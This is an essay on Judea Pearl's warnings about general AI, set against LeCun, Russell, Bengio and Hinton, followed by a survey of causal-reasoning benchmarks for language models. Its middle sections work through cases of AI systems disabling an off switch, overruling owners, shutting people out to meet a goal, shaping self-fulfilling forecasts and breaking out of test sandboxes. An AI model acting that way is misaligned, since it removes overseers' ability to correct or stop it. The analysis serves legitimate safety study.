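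Minutes after saying in the same interview that he didn't know how anyone could control general AI, Pearl said he would like researchers to shift their emphasis from machine learning to general AI. He complained that ChatGPT had slowed progress towards it. When Mackenzie suggested that the delay might be a good thing, Pearl replied, "Here, I am torn." He thought it might be a blessing that ChatGPT was "so stupid" and society "so intoxicated with it", because the enthusiasm might keep us safe from creating the new species.

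Pearl can consistently believe that language models are a poor route to AGI and that AGI would be dangerous. But the comfort he takes from the delay depends on his being right about language models. If they can lead to AGI, enthusiasm for them is bringing the new species closer, and people who share his low opinion of them will be slow to notice.

Even if language models can't reach AGI alone, they may help researchers reach it sooner. Pearl would use them for the statistical part of his own approach, and he told The Peterman Pod that "we know exactly where it's going to fit in". Money spent on language models therefore pays for one of the components he thinks AGI needs. Researchers could use the same computers to develop the others, and a model that writes good software could help. Enthusiasm for language models delays AGI only if it takes more from the rest of the work than it contributes.

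### Rules, committees and curiosity

Pearl's proposals are modest. He told Mackenzie that "some regulation is needed" to keep the technology away from people who would do harm with it, though he didn't specify any rules. When Mackenzie asked whether he was pessimistic about giving machines human-compatible ethics fast enough, he answered that people could try forming a committee to regulate AI, but he didn't know what it would do.

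In *The Book of Why*, Pearl had been more hopeful about scientists' ability to regulate themselves. He praises the 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, where scientists agreed on safety practices for recombinant DNA that held up well over the next four decades. He also discusses a 2017 conference on AI, modelled on the first, which produced twenty-three principles. One is that highly autonomous systems should have goals that people can be sure will agree with human values. Pearl finds this principle "rather vague" but suggests giving it practical meaning by requiring machines to declare their intentions and discuss causes and effects with people.

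Such a rule would help with an honest machine, but a machine capable of blackmailing its owner could also lie about its intentions, so inspectors would need a way to check what it declared. This is why Pearl's later doubt about committees is reasonable. The biologists at Asilomar knew what they had to contain and had ways to contain it, such as using bacteria that couldn't survive outside the laboratory. A committee on general AI would have to write rules without knowing which would work.

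Still, a committee doesn't have to know how to control a machine to stop people from building one. Irving argues for a pause because the basic questions remain open. Pearl overlooks this option in his reply to Mackenzie, and his uncertainty is a fair argument for it. A pause would also have drawbacks, including the loss of medical discoveries that better machines might make, and somebody would have to enforce it.

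Pearl has no plans to stop his own research. He told Harris that he works towards such a species only indirectly, because he wants to understand intelligence in general and himself in particular. He gave The Peterman Pod the same reason, calling himself "an egotistic organism."

Whether Pearl should stop his work depends on how much it changes the risk of catastrophe. In his notation, that change is P(catastrophe | do(he continues)) minus P(catastrophe | do(he stops)). It could be tiny even if the overall risk is large, because many other people are working on AI. It could be negative if causal models make machines easier to inspect and correct. His motive doesn't affect it, since anyone who wants to build the new species can use a published method for computing counterfactuals. Pearl thinks a machine would need curiosity as strong as ours, and he is still curious despite concluding that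 the result could be horrifying.

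## Three views opposed to Pearl's

Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, each disagree with Pearl in a different way. LeCun wants to build machines with causal models and sees no danger in them. Bengio and Stuart Russell do see a danger, but both have proposed designs that might avoid it. Hinton, Bengio and several people at AI companies think the danger could come from the kind of system companies are building now, without the causal breakthrough Pearl is waiting for.

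### LeCun: clever machines with no wish to rule

LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, founded and now chairs the company AMI Labs. He agrees with Pearl about much of the route to strong AI. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says he has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in every domain, but that this will take conceptual breakthroughs as well as scale. He wants a machine to have a "world model", which predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an imagined action. He calls this a causal model, and it belongs on the middle rung of Pearl's ladder because it predicts the results of interventions.

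LeCun disagrees with Pearl about what such a machine would want. Machines will desire domination only "if we hardwire it into them", he said, according to ThePrint, and of course we won't. He thinks people have this desire because they are social animals who crave prestige. He says chimpanzees, baboons and wolves, which live in hierarchies, have it too, while orangutans, which are clever but mostly solitary, do not. He also argues that the cleverest people usually aren't the ones who rule, and that many politicians have smarter advisers who don't want the job. LeCun expects scientists to direct AI systems as professors direct PhD students, and says that "we will still be their boss" even when the machines are better at research.

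This argument separates intelligence from ambition, which Pearl treats as one in his comparison with the Neanderthals. But orangutans are a poor example, because people have driven them close to extinction by clearing forests for timber and palm oil, without needing any wish to dominate them. The example of PhD students is not much more reassuring, since LeCun himself says the goal of supervising them is to make them autonomous.

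Pearl says babies bang their toys until they feel in control, but LeCun thinks they play only to find out whether their predictions are right. He says a learner should predict how reliable its predictions are and, where it is unsure, act, watch the result and correct its model. Babies of about eight months throw one toy after another from a high chair and watch each one fall. By ten months they know that things fall, and a helium balloon fascinates them because it doesn't.

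A toy that moved by itself on a regular schedule would distinguish the two explanations. If LeCun is right, a baby should soon lose interest in the toy, but if Pearl is right, the baby should stay restless because it can't make the toy stop. Pearl is probably right that real babies enjoy having influence. In the 1960s, the psychologist Carolyn Rovee-Collier tied a ribbon from infants' feet to a mobile above the crib and found that the infants kicked much more when kicking moved the mobile. But an engineer could give a machine the curiosity LeCun describes without the pleasure in control.

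Even that milder curiosity would give a machine a reason to experiment on people, because they are harder to predict than toys. LeCun relies on guardrails to prevent such experiments.

### Coffee within guardrails

LeCun calls his design "objective-driven AI". The Decoder lists some of the guardrails he has in mind, including subservience to humans, empathy and many simple rules, such as not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife. He compares them to the instincts that evolution gave animals. *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) reproduces a post in which he insists that the machine must obey its goals and guardrails "by construction". The machine would use its world model to predict the result of each plan, discard the plans that break a guardrail and choose the best of those left.

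Suppose a robot has to carry hot coffee to the study as quickly as it can. Its guardrail rules out any plan with more than a 1% predicted chance of bumping into someone.

| Plan | Time | Predicted chance of a collision | Real chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the nursery | 30 seconds | 0.5% | 5% |
| Through the living room, among the guests | 40 seconds | 3% | 3% |
| Through the living room, after shutting the guests out | 50 seconds | 0% | 0% |
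| Along the hall | 60 seconds | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The robot goes through the nursery because its world model doesn't include a baby who has just learned to crawl. It has obeyed the guardrail, which applies to what the robot predicts, but its prediction was wrong. If the designers correct the model, the robot's next choice is to shut the guests out of the living room. It developed the goal of keeping people out of the way, which nobody gave it, while searching for the quickest plan the rules allowed.

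Harris suggested to Pearl that LeCun might be one of those who think a machine can't form goals its makers didn't anticipate. Pearl answered with his argument about the baby in the crib. The coffee robot supports part of that answer, because it forms a new goal of shutting people out. That goal is only a step towards the one its owner set, but the guests are still shut out. Pearl has in mind a machine that plays with people for its own satisfaction, and he doesn't explain how that would arise in a machine whose every plan must serve an objective that people gave it.

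LeCun could add a rule about doors, and another after the next surprise. Engineers made flying safe in roughly this way, and in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* he compares the level of risk with that of aeroplanes. He said in Seoul in October 2026, according to the Korean news site iNews24, that AI develops gradually in many fields at once, so a machine with superhuman powers can't suddenly appear and rule us. If he is right about the pace, engineers will see small failures before large ones become possible. But they learned to make airliners safe from a long series of crashes, and that method doesn't work for a failure that leaves nobody able to correct it.

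The guardrail of subservience alone might cover doors and everything else. But to obey it, the robot would have to work out what people want, including things nobody thought to tell it.

### Russell's off switch

Russell's proposal starts from the robot's ignorance of what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, analyses a simple case. A robot with an ordinary fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch even if it has no fear of death, because, as Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The robot in the game instead aims at whatever is good for its owner, but isn't sure what that is. It can bypass the switch and act at once, turn itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the owner can let it go ahead or press the switch.

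Imagine that the robot is thinking of throwing out some old boxes in the garage. It believes there is an 80% chance that they contain junk, in which case clearing them is worth 10 points to the owner. There is a 20% chance that they contain family photographs, and then throwing them out costs her 20 points. The owner knows what is in the boxes. The robot's options have these expected values:

- Act at once: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.
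- Switch itself off: 0.
- Announce the plan and wait: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

The owner will press the switch only if the boxes contain photographs, so the robot does best by waiting and has its own reason to leave the switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the human always chooses well, the robot never gains by disabling the switch, and it loses by doing so if it thinks its plan might be either good or bad for her.

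Real owners make mistakes. In the next table, the owner sometimes makes the wrong decision, whatever is in the boxes.

| Robot's confidence that the boxes are junk | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting if she never errs | Value of waiting if she errs 10% of the time | Error rate above which the robot acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 6.8 | 33% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 0% |

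A robot that is 80% sure will defer to an owner who is wrong almost a third of the time. At 99%, it overrules her if she is wrong more than about one time in fifty, and a robot that is certain overrules anyone who is ever wrong. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds the same pattern when the robot has to estimate the person's preferences from what she communicates. If her rationality is limited, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

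A robot is sometimes right to overrule people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and think it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. The problem is that an overconfident robot may treat a competent adult the same way. Designers can't solve this by making the robot doubt everything, because a robot that is far too unsure is of little use, and it loses more of its usefulness the more actions it has to choose from.

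Pearl's reply, that a new species could get around such guidelines, doesn't quite fit this design. The robot in the game waits because waiting best serves its own objective, so there is no conflicting guideline for it to get around.

Pearl's objection is stronger if the robot also has the urge for control that he thinks general intelligence needs. Suppose the robot values being in control, in addition to the owner's interests. If the owner never errs, a robot that is 80% confident will disable the switch when control is worth more than 4 points to it. At 99% confidence, it will do so when control is worth more than 0.2 points. A small urge that did no harm while the robot was uncertain could therefore lead it to disable the switch once it had learned a lot about its owner.

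The proof also requires the robot to treat its owner's decision as evidence about what is good for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that if the robot treats her as an ordinary part of its environment, waiting is never better than the best alternative. For example, a robot might believe that she presses the switch 20% of the time regardless of what is in the boxes. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 points, less than the 4 points for acting at once. Pearl's robot baby sees people as part of its surroundings, along with the toys, so Russell's result doesn't cover it.

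Even a robot that wants only what is good for its owner could get around the switch in another way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that in their game the human is the robot's only source of information. If the robot could open the boxes, it might disable the switch, look inside and then decide. That would be worth 8 points, compared with 6.8 for waiting for an owner who errs 10% of the time. The owner would be better off this time, but she couldn't switch the robot off the next time it misjudged her.

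Russell's mathematics thus describes a machine that would accept correction, but not how to train one or keep it correctable. It does not provide the assurance that Pearl thinks no design can give, because it covers only a single decision and relies on assumptions that a much more capable machine might not satisfy.

### Bengio's scientist without goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and his colleagues propose building *Scientist AI* instead of an agent. It would explain the world and answer questions about it but would not act in it. One part of the system would produce theories that might explain the data, and another would answer questions by weighing those theories by their probability.

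Suppose someone asks whether a new pesticide will wipe out the local bees. The most likely theory has a probability of 70% and implies a 1% chance that it will. A rival theory has a probability of 30% and implies a 40% chance. The system's answer is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 40%, or 12.7%. A system that used only the most likely theory would answer 1%. The difference would matter if people used Scientist AI to check other machines' plans, which is one of the uses Bengio and his colleagues foresee. A checker that blocked any plan with more than a 5% chance of disaster would stop the pesticide if it weighed both theories, but approve it if it used only the most likely one. The other uses are to help human scientists and to help researchers build smarter AI more safely.

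A system that only answers questions can still influence the world through its answers. A bank might have a 30% chance of failing if a forecaster says it is safe, but a 99% chance if the forecaster predicts failure, because depositors would panic. A machine trained to make forecasts that come true would do better to predict failure, because it would be right 99% of the time instead of 70%.

Bengio and his colleagues propose two defences against this. They would fix the training objective so that it doesn't depend on what happens when the system interacts with the world, and they would restrict the system to counterfactual questions. In the example, the machine would estimate P(the bank fails | do(nobody sees the forecast)), and its forecast can't affect a world in which nobody sees it. The same remedy would stop a house robot from locking its owner in to make his evenings predictable.

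LeCun rejects the idea. In his February post he wrote that no system can do anything useful without an objective, and that AI systems should have goals they can't help pursuing. He is partly right, since giving accurate answers is also an objective. But an objective about answers gives a machine less reason to interfere than an objective about the bank. For example, a chess program that only has to name the best move gains nothing by tampering with the pieces.

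Scientist AI also challenges the link Pearl draws between understanding the world and wanting to control it. His mathematics doesn't require that link, because the hierarchy theorem holds regardless of who carried out an experiment. A machine could learn from trials that people have already run and suggest which one they should run next. It would then have the information it needs without the ability or desire to act on the world itself.

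Pearl doesn't discuss Bengio's proposal in either of his 2026 interviews. His remark that a machine without curiosity wouldn't be like us doesn't refute it, because Bengio isn't trying to build something like us. A better objection is that people could easily turn such a system into an agent. A program could repeatedly ask it which action would most probably make the program's owner rich, and carry out each answer. The questions would supply the goal the designers left out. Bengio's design may well show that understanding can exist without a wish for control, but it can't prevent other people from giving a system that wish.

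### Danger without a breakthrough

Pearl's doubts about language models give his warning a delay, and many people who work on these models don't believe there is one.

In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) does not share the fear that AI will kill everyone, but describes how public that fear became in September. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and said both companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Days later Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, published an essay calling on laboratories and governments to pace the development of AI. According to Franzen, Amodei wrote that AI could take over the entire internet in six to twelve months.

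Pearl would object to Hubinger's number, as he does to all such numbers. But Amodei's example is harder for him to dismiss, because it doesn't involve strong AI in Pearl's sense. A program that spreads from computer to computer needs to be good at finding weaknesses in software, but it doesn't need to understand cancer or regret anything. It could also draw on the large amount programmers have written about breaking into computers.

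Bengio also worries about the goals machines may develop. In May 2026 he warned that humanity risked extinction within ten years from machines with their own "preservation goals", according to *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). LeCun's criticism of language models suggests where such goals could come from. In his February post he called these models intrinsically unsafe because they have no objectives and merely emulate the people who wrote their training text. That fits Russell's warning that machines can pick up human drives by imitation. LeCun's assurance that we won't hardwire a desire for domination therefore applies better to the machines he would like to build than to those already in use.

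Even so, LeCun is untroubled. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, asked him about the cases that year in which AI agents had broken out of tests. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said, and he blamed leaky sandboxes, the closed-off systems meant to contain them. That may be a fair account of why the agents acted as they did, but it is less reassuring about control, since the robot that shuts guests out of the living room is also doing what someone asked. LeCun also called Amodei "deluded" and said that people in AI safety usually have an agenda. His own company is betting on a rival method, but neither that nor any agenda in AI safety settles who is right.

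According to Fortune (2025), Hinton thinks it is only a matter of time before AI becomes power-hungry enough to threaten people. He wants companies to give their models "maternal instincts" so that they treat us as their babies. LeCun wrote on LinkedIn that Hinton's proposal was a simplified version of what he himself had been recommending for years. They disagree more about whether anyone will apply the remedy in time than about the remedy itself.

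Pearl nevertheless counts Hinton as an ally on the limits of language models. He told Harris that Hinton had said, without mentioning causal reasoning, that they were not the way to AGI. Harris replied that he hadn't heard that. On The Peterman Pod, Pearl said Hinton had "just" announced, a few months earlier, that the field was at a dead end, but he didn't say where. Hinton did tell Axios in 2017 that researchers should perhaps throw away back-propagation, the standard method of training neural networks, and start again. But when he left Google in 2023 to speak about the dangers of AI, he said that large language models had changed his mind and that back-propagation might be better than whatever the brain uses. Pearl's account doesn't fit well with that, so it would be unwise to rely much on Hinton's support.

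When Harris asked Pearl which of the field's other senior figures disagreed with him, Pearl said he didn't think they disagreed about causation; they just didn't address it. That is unfair to LeCun and Bengio, neither of whom simply wants to make language models larger. LeCun describes his world models as causal, and Bengio has worked for years on getting neural networks to learn causal structure.

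Pearl dismisses what the companies say. When The Peterman Pod's host mentioned people at Anthropic who expected AGI within three to five years, Pearl complained about claims that programmers can now produce consciousness. He wanted anyone who says so to define consciousness, propose a test for it and explain which principle had held researchers back until now. "I don't buy this, and I don't read them even," he said. His demands are sensible for someone who claims to have built a conscious machine, but they don't answer Amodei, because a program can take over computers without being conscious. Someone who doesn't read the companies' reports may also miss evidence about what their systems can do.

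A person can also share Pearl's doubts about scaling without finding them reassuring. Russell told New Scientist in 2025 that the vast investment in scaling, without a comparable effort to understand the systems, had always seemed misplaced to him, yet he is among the most prominent people warning about loss of control. If scaling fails, the companies will still have their money, their computers and a strong reason to look for whatever is missing, and nobody knows how long it would take to find.

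### Where the facts could decide

Some of this disagreement is about definitions, such as whether a system that only answers questions counts as intelligent. The rest is about two questions that experiments can help answer.

One question is whether today's systems can already reason about causes in situations their training text doesn't cover. Pearl and LeCun both expect language models to fail at this. If they are wrong, Pearl's warning about causal machines applies to products already in use. If they are right, people at Anthropic may have more time than they fear, though a machine that can only imitate might still do serious damage.

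The other question is whether capable agents come to seek control without being asked. LeCun says they won't unless engineers design them to. Pearl says they will if they are curious enough to be intelligent, and Hinton thinks they eventually will. Russell and Bengio offer designs that would remove the motive, but those designs are worth their drawbacks only if ordinary agents tend to acquire it.

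## Whether today's systems reason causally

People use "causal reasoning" for three abilities, and a system may have some without the others. It may answer causal questions in words, such as whether altitude affects temperature. It may work out causes from measurements and experiments that nobody has interpreted. Or it may contain something that functions as a causal model, even if it can't describe that model.

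Pearl conceded in 2023 that text can supply answers about causes, so a system's correct verbal answers are now weak evidence against his view. His raw-data test is whether a system can work out causes from data. It also matters whether a system contains a causal model, because if training alone can produce one, nobody has to program it in.

### Reciting causes

In *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*, Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues (2023) gave models the names of two variables and asked which caused the other. Their best method, which used GPT-4, was right 97% of the time, 13 percentage points better than earlier algorithms that had to infer the direction from measurements. GPT-4 had no measurements and only had to recognise the names. It could also reproduce part of the test set from memory.

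Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, offered an explanation for such results. They describe a "meta" causal model, whose variables are facts about other causal models. For example, air gets colder higher up, people who know this write about it, and a system trained on their sentences learns which words go together. It can then state that altitude affects temperature without having learned from measurements of either. Zečević and colleagues conjecture that this is what happens whenever a language model gets causal inference right. Their tests suggested that the models of the time were poor even at repeating causal facts from their training text.

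Others described similar limits. In *Understanding Causality with Large Language Models* (2023), Zhang, Bauer and colleagues thought models could answer questions from existing causal knowledge, like several experts combined, but could not yet discover new knowledge satisfactorily. The survey *Large Language Models and Causal Inference in Collaboration* (2024) reports that ChatGPT was worse at telling causation from correlation than BERT, a much smaller and older model trained specifically for the task.

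Two benchmarks from the same period made it harder to answer from memory. *CLadder* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) has about 10,000 yes-or-no questions covering all three rungs of Pearl's ladder, each with the probabilities needed to calculate the answer. GPT-4 got about 62% right, or 70% when prompted to work through the causal diagram step by step. Guessing would get about half right.

The other benchmark, Corr2Cause, tests whether models can infer causes when told only which variables are correlated. Suppose A and C are both correlated with B but not with each other, and there are no other variables. If B caused both of them, or if the influence ran from A through B to C, then A and C would normally be correlated too. So A and C must both be causes of B. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that seventeen models did little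 better than chance at such problems. Extra training helped, but the improvement largely disappeared when the researchers renamed the variables or reworded the questions, as one would expect if the models were repeating learned patterns rather than reasoning.

These results are out of date because the models are from 2023 or earlier. Newer tests still disguise the variables and also let the system run experiments.

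### Variables without names

*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests systems in simulated worlds where several variables, labelled with random strings, may influence an outcome. The system has a budget for making observations and running experiments, in which it sets some variables to chosen values and sees what happens to the rest. Experiments use more of the budget than observations. At the end, the system must name the variables that directly affect the outcome and estimate how strongly they do so.

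Finding the direct causes is the hard part. Suppose each unit of X adds 2 units to M, each unit of M adds 3 units to the outcome Y, and X has no other influence on Y. If an experimenter raises X by 1 and lets M change, Y rises by 6, so X looks like a direct cause. If the experimenter holds M fixed while raising X, Y doesn't change. If each unit of X also directly subtracted 6 from Y, the two effects would cancel, and an experimenter who didn't hold M fixed would miss the direct cause.

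In one comparison, GPT-6 Astra named exactly the right causes every time. Two other models that ran controlled experiments (holding the other variables fixed) without being prompted did so 60% and 53% of the time. More expensive models did not always do better. On a harder set, a "flash" model, a type built to be fast and cheap, got 91% exactly right, while a "pro" model from the same family got 36%.

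Liu and colleagues studied one weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, more closely. It found the right causes in 14 of 15 worlds when given data from controlled experiments, which hold the other variables fixed, but in only 9 when the experiments left those variables free. When it had to design its own experiments, it usually didn't control them. It ran no controlled experiments in fifteen tasks that gave it the causal diagram and asked only for the strength of each effect. A budget 125 times larger raised its success rate from 17% to 78%, mostly because it tested more variables, though it still hardly ever held the others fixed.

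Across all thirteen models, Liu and colleagues attribute 94.5% of errors to poor experiments rather than to misreading good evidence. Some of these errors may instead be faulty analysis, because the scoring counts a variable as untested if the system judged it only by statistical analysis of observational records. But the experiments on Sonnet support the same conclusion, since it did much better with good data than without.

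The researchers then added a five-step procedure to the instructions. Three models that had never run controlled experiments began running between 2.7 and 4.5 per task, and found the right causes in 87%, 73% and 40% of tasks. These models had almost certainly come across the idea of holding other things constant in training, since many textbooks explain it, but they didn't use it until they were told to. This is good evidence for Pearl's view that a model can absorb what people write about science without being able to do science. But Astra ran controlled experiments unprompted, which is evidence against applying that view to every language model.

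Astra could not have borrowed the answers, because Liu and colleagues had just made up the variables and nobody had written about them. It could have borrowed the method, but human scientists borrow methods too. The result is limited because the worlds are easy, with no hidden common causes and only linear equations. Liu and colleagues also wrote a short statistical program that screens the variables, runs one controlled experiment on each and applies a standard test. It found exactly the right causes in 299 of 300 trials. The samples are also small. One comparison used fifteen worlds, and a system that succeeds 82% of the time would get all fifteen right about once in twenty attempts.

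### Finding a hidden fault

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder problem. The system has fifteen experiments to find out why something has gone wrong in a greenhouse, data centre or hospital ward and to recommend a repair. It can choose from about 25 controls. Their names are realistic, but the researchers assign each control's causal role at random, so a system that relies on what it has read about fertiliser, for example, will often be wrong.

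In some worlds, the records make a helpful control look harmful. In others, a control improves the reported result without improving anything that matters, just as warming a thermometer raises its reading without heating the room. A repair counts as working if it achieves at least 90% of the improvement of the best known repair. To pass fully, the system must also explain the fault by identifying the signal that marks the hidden cause, the misleading correlations, and the direction in which each important control works.

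Astra passed fully in 43% of worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and every model with public weights passed in fewer than 4%. The table shows how often three of the systems found a working repair, with or without a correct explanation, for some of the nine types of fault.

| Type of fault | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records suggest turning a control the wrong way | 56% | 39% | 38% |
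| A control improves only the reported result | 78% | 72% | 72% |
| A control works only within a range of doses | 72% | 61% | 37% |
| Two controls work mainly in combination | 61% | 50% | 3% |
| Two independent causes, both needing repair | 6% | 0% | 2% |
| A treatment helps one group and harms another, with a second fault as well | 6% | 0% | 0% |

The first row is the most relevant to Pearl because a machine that only followed correlations would fail those worlds. Astra repaired more than half of them by running experiments, which Pearl accepts as a way to learn about causes. The last two rows show the limits of even the best system. With three runs on six worlds of each type, Astra's 6% is one success in eighteen attempts.

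Astra found a working repair in 53% of worlds overall, while a simple script that ranks the controls by their correlation with the outcome and tests them in order found one in 51%. The script also fails on the faults in the last two rows, and it gives little information about the mechanism. The comparison is a little unfair to Astra, because the script keeps all its data, while the language models see only their latest result and their own notes unless they write code to analyse earlier data. When Chen and colleagues let Astra see the whole history, the share of worlds it passed fully rose from 41% in its first run to 56%. Still, if Astra investigates like a scientist, it should do clearly better than a script that tries the most promising controls one by one.

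Chen and colleagues also tested a much easier task, in which the question specifies the comparison to make. For example, a model might have to say whether changing one named variable affects another, and it can request experimental data before answering. Nine of seventeen models got at least 96% of these questions right in at least one set-up. In 2018, Pearl wrote that no learning machine in operation could answer questions about new interventions. Many now can, if they have access to experiments and someone has already worked out what to ask.

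Language models did worse in *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026), where systems had to draw the whole causal diagram after a limited number of interventions. The score penalised both missing and invented arrows. A classical algorithm that removes arrows between variables when the data show no direct link scored 42.7%, with help from a simple rule for choosing interventions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 31.7%, and GPT-5.4 scored 22.9%, slightly below the 23.6% for diagrams drawn at random. The language models drew too many arrows and got more of them wrong. Deb and colleagues present these figures as a check on their benchmark, and neither model is among the strongest available now, so the scores are better evidence of the kind of mistake language models make than of today's limits.

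### Reading a causal model from an agent's choices

A system can pass a test without describing the causal model it used, or without using one at all. But in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that good performance is enough to show that an agent has learned a causal model, under certain conditions on how well the agent copes when its surroundings change.

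They give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had an unfamiliar treatment. The treatment cures some diseases and causes side effects, so the patterns she learned elsewhere no longer hold. She can't learn the new ones by giving random treatments and watching what happens. If she still makes good decisions, and would after any other change of this kind, she must know how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another.

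The proof recovers this knowledge from the agent's choices. Suppose an agent bets on whether a pavement it can't see is wet, and wins one point if it is right. Rain wets the pavement on 30% of days when someone has forced the sprinkler off. An observer who doesn't know this figure tells the agent that the sprinkler has been forced off with probability *q*, and that otherwise somebody has soaked the pavement with a hose. The chance of a wet pavement is then

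0.3*q* + (1 − *q*).

The agent should bet on wet when *q* is small and on dry when *q* is close to 1. It should switch when the chance of wet is exactly one half, which happens at *q* = 5/7. An observer who sees the switch can work out the unknown chance *p* = P(wet | do(sprinkler off)) without looking at the pavement. At the switch, *pq* + 1 − *q* = 0.5, so *p* = 1 − 0.5/*q* = 0.3.

The observer can repeat this with the sprinkler forced on. If the answer is now 90%, the sprinkler affects the pavement. If both answers are the same, it doesn't, although the sprinkler and the wet pavement might still be correlated because a sensor turns the sprinkler on when the pavement gets wet. By asking enough questions like these, the observer can work out the whole causal diagram and its probabilities, at least for everything that influences the agent's success.

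Richens and Everitt also cover agents that fall slightly short of the best possible result, since real agents make mistakes. If the agent betting on the pavement may average up to 0.1 points less than perfect play, it might switch anywhere between *q* = 0.64 and *q* = 0.79. The observer would then estimate the 30% figure at somewhere between 22% and 36%. An error that large could hide weak causal effects, so the result guarantees a less accurate model when the agent is less reliable.

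The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- the variables have finitely many values, and the causal model includes all common causes, though the agent need not observe them;
- the agent's decision affects how well it does, but not the variables it is making the decision about;
- the best decision depends on how likely different states of the world are;
- the agent does well after every local change to any variable, and after random mixtures of such changes.

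Richens and Everitt's theorem, like the hierarchy theorem, allows exceptions of measure zero. They expect that they could drop its restriction on what decisions affect. The last assumption is much harder to satisfy. In the repair task, even Astra failed in about half the worlds, so the theorem does not establish that Astra has a complete causal model. An agent that handles some changes well may still have learned part of a causal model.

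### Why both sides can use the theorem

Pearl has argued for years that human-level intelligence needs causal models, and Richens and Everitt's result is the best mathematical support he has. An agent can't cope with every change by learning correlations alone, however many it learns. Richens and Everitt also point out that training an agent to do well in many environments encourages it to learn a causal model but doesn't guarantee that it can. If the training data fit several causal models equally well, the agent can't tell which is right, and it will fail after some change.

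But the proof doesn't depend on how the agent works or who built it, so it also covers a neural network that nobody gave a causal diagram. If such a network adapted well enough, Pearl could still say that it had a causal model, but not that somebody had to supply it.

The theorem shows that the agent's choices contain the information in a causal model. An enormous list of the right decision for every possible change would contain it too. But by Pearl's argument about the size of such lists, no real machine could store one for a world of any complexity, so a compact agent that met the conditions must have found a shorter way to represent the same information. The theorem reaches only the middle rung of Pearl's ladder, because it recovers the effects of interventions but not the counterfactuals that regret depends on.

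In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a related result about agents that act on their surroundings, as a robot does. The agent must achieve new goals in one unchanging environment with finitely many states. It can see all the states and get from any one to any other. A goal may require several steps in order, such as finding an engineer and then reporting a broken machine.

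Their proof uses choices between two goals. Suppose a robot can either open a sticky door at most 70 times in 100 tries or open it more than 70 times, and has to show by its first action which it will attempt. Its choice reveals which it thinks is likelier to succeed. Varying the number from 0 to 100 shows roughly how often the door opens. If the agent handles goals of up to *n* steps, and its success rate is never more than a fraction δ below the best possible, the error in an estimated probability *P* is at most

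√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

For an event with a true probability of 50%, this gives the following limits.

| Steps in the longest goals | Agent achieves at least 90% of the best success rate | Agent achieves at least 10% of it |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

An agent that often fails at very long tasks can therefore reveal as much as one that is reliable at shorter ones. In a small test with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered a fairly accurate model even from an agent that failed some goals completely. But they also prove that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action can behave perfectly without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities. A later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the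 result to agents that can't see everything.

The model in this follow-up predicts what the agent's actions will do, which is less than a full causal model. For example, a ship's robot might know how each course it steers changes both the barometer reading and the weather. It could then reach any achievable combination of the two without knowing which one influences the other. It would run into trouble only if someone broke the barometer. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to a changed environment requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an unchanged one. A language-model agent could thus become very capable at many tasks while still having gaps in its causal knowledge, which would appear when conditions changed.

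Researchers can also look for a model inside the network. Richens and Everitt cite a study of a small language model that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves. Researchers found a representation of the board in the model's internal activity. When they altered this representation, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, even when that board could never arise in a real game. So training on sequences of symbols can produce a working model of what the symbols describe. Othello is a favourable case, because the moves determine the board completely, whereas a hospital's records leave out many things that affect a patient.

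### Learning the rules by playing

ARC-AGI-3 tests adaptation more directly than most benchmarks. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of small games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. The player has a few keys and can sometimes click on a square, but gets no instructions, so it has to discover what the keys do, how the objects behave and what counts as winning. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, so blind trial and error scores poorly.

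The designers tried to make recall useless by avoiding words, numbers and familiar symbols, and by requiring each game to differ from existing video games and from the others in the set. They ran random players for up to a million moves to check that nobody could pass the levels after the first by luck. People can solve all the games.

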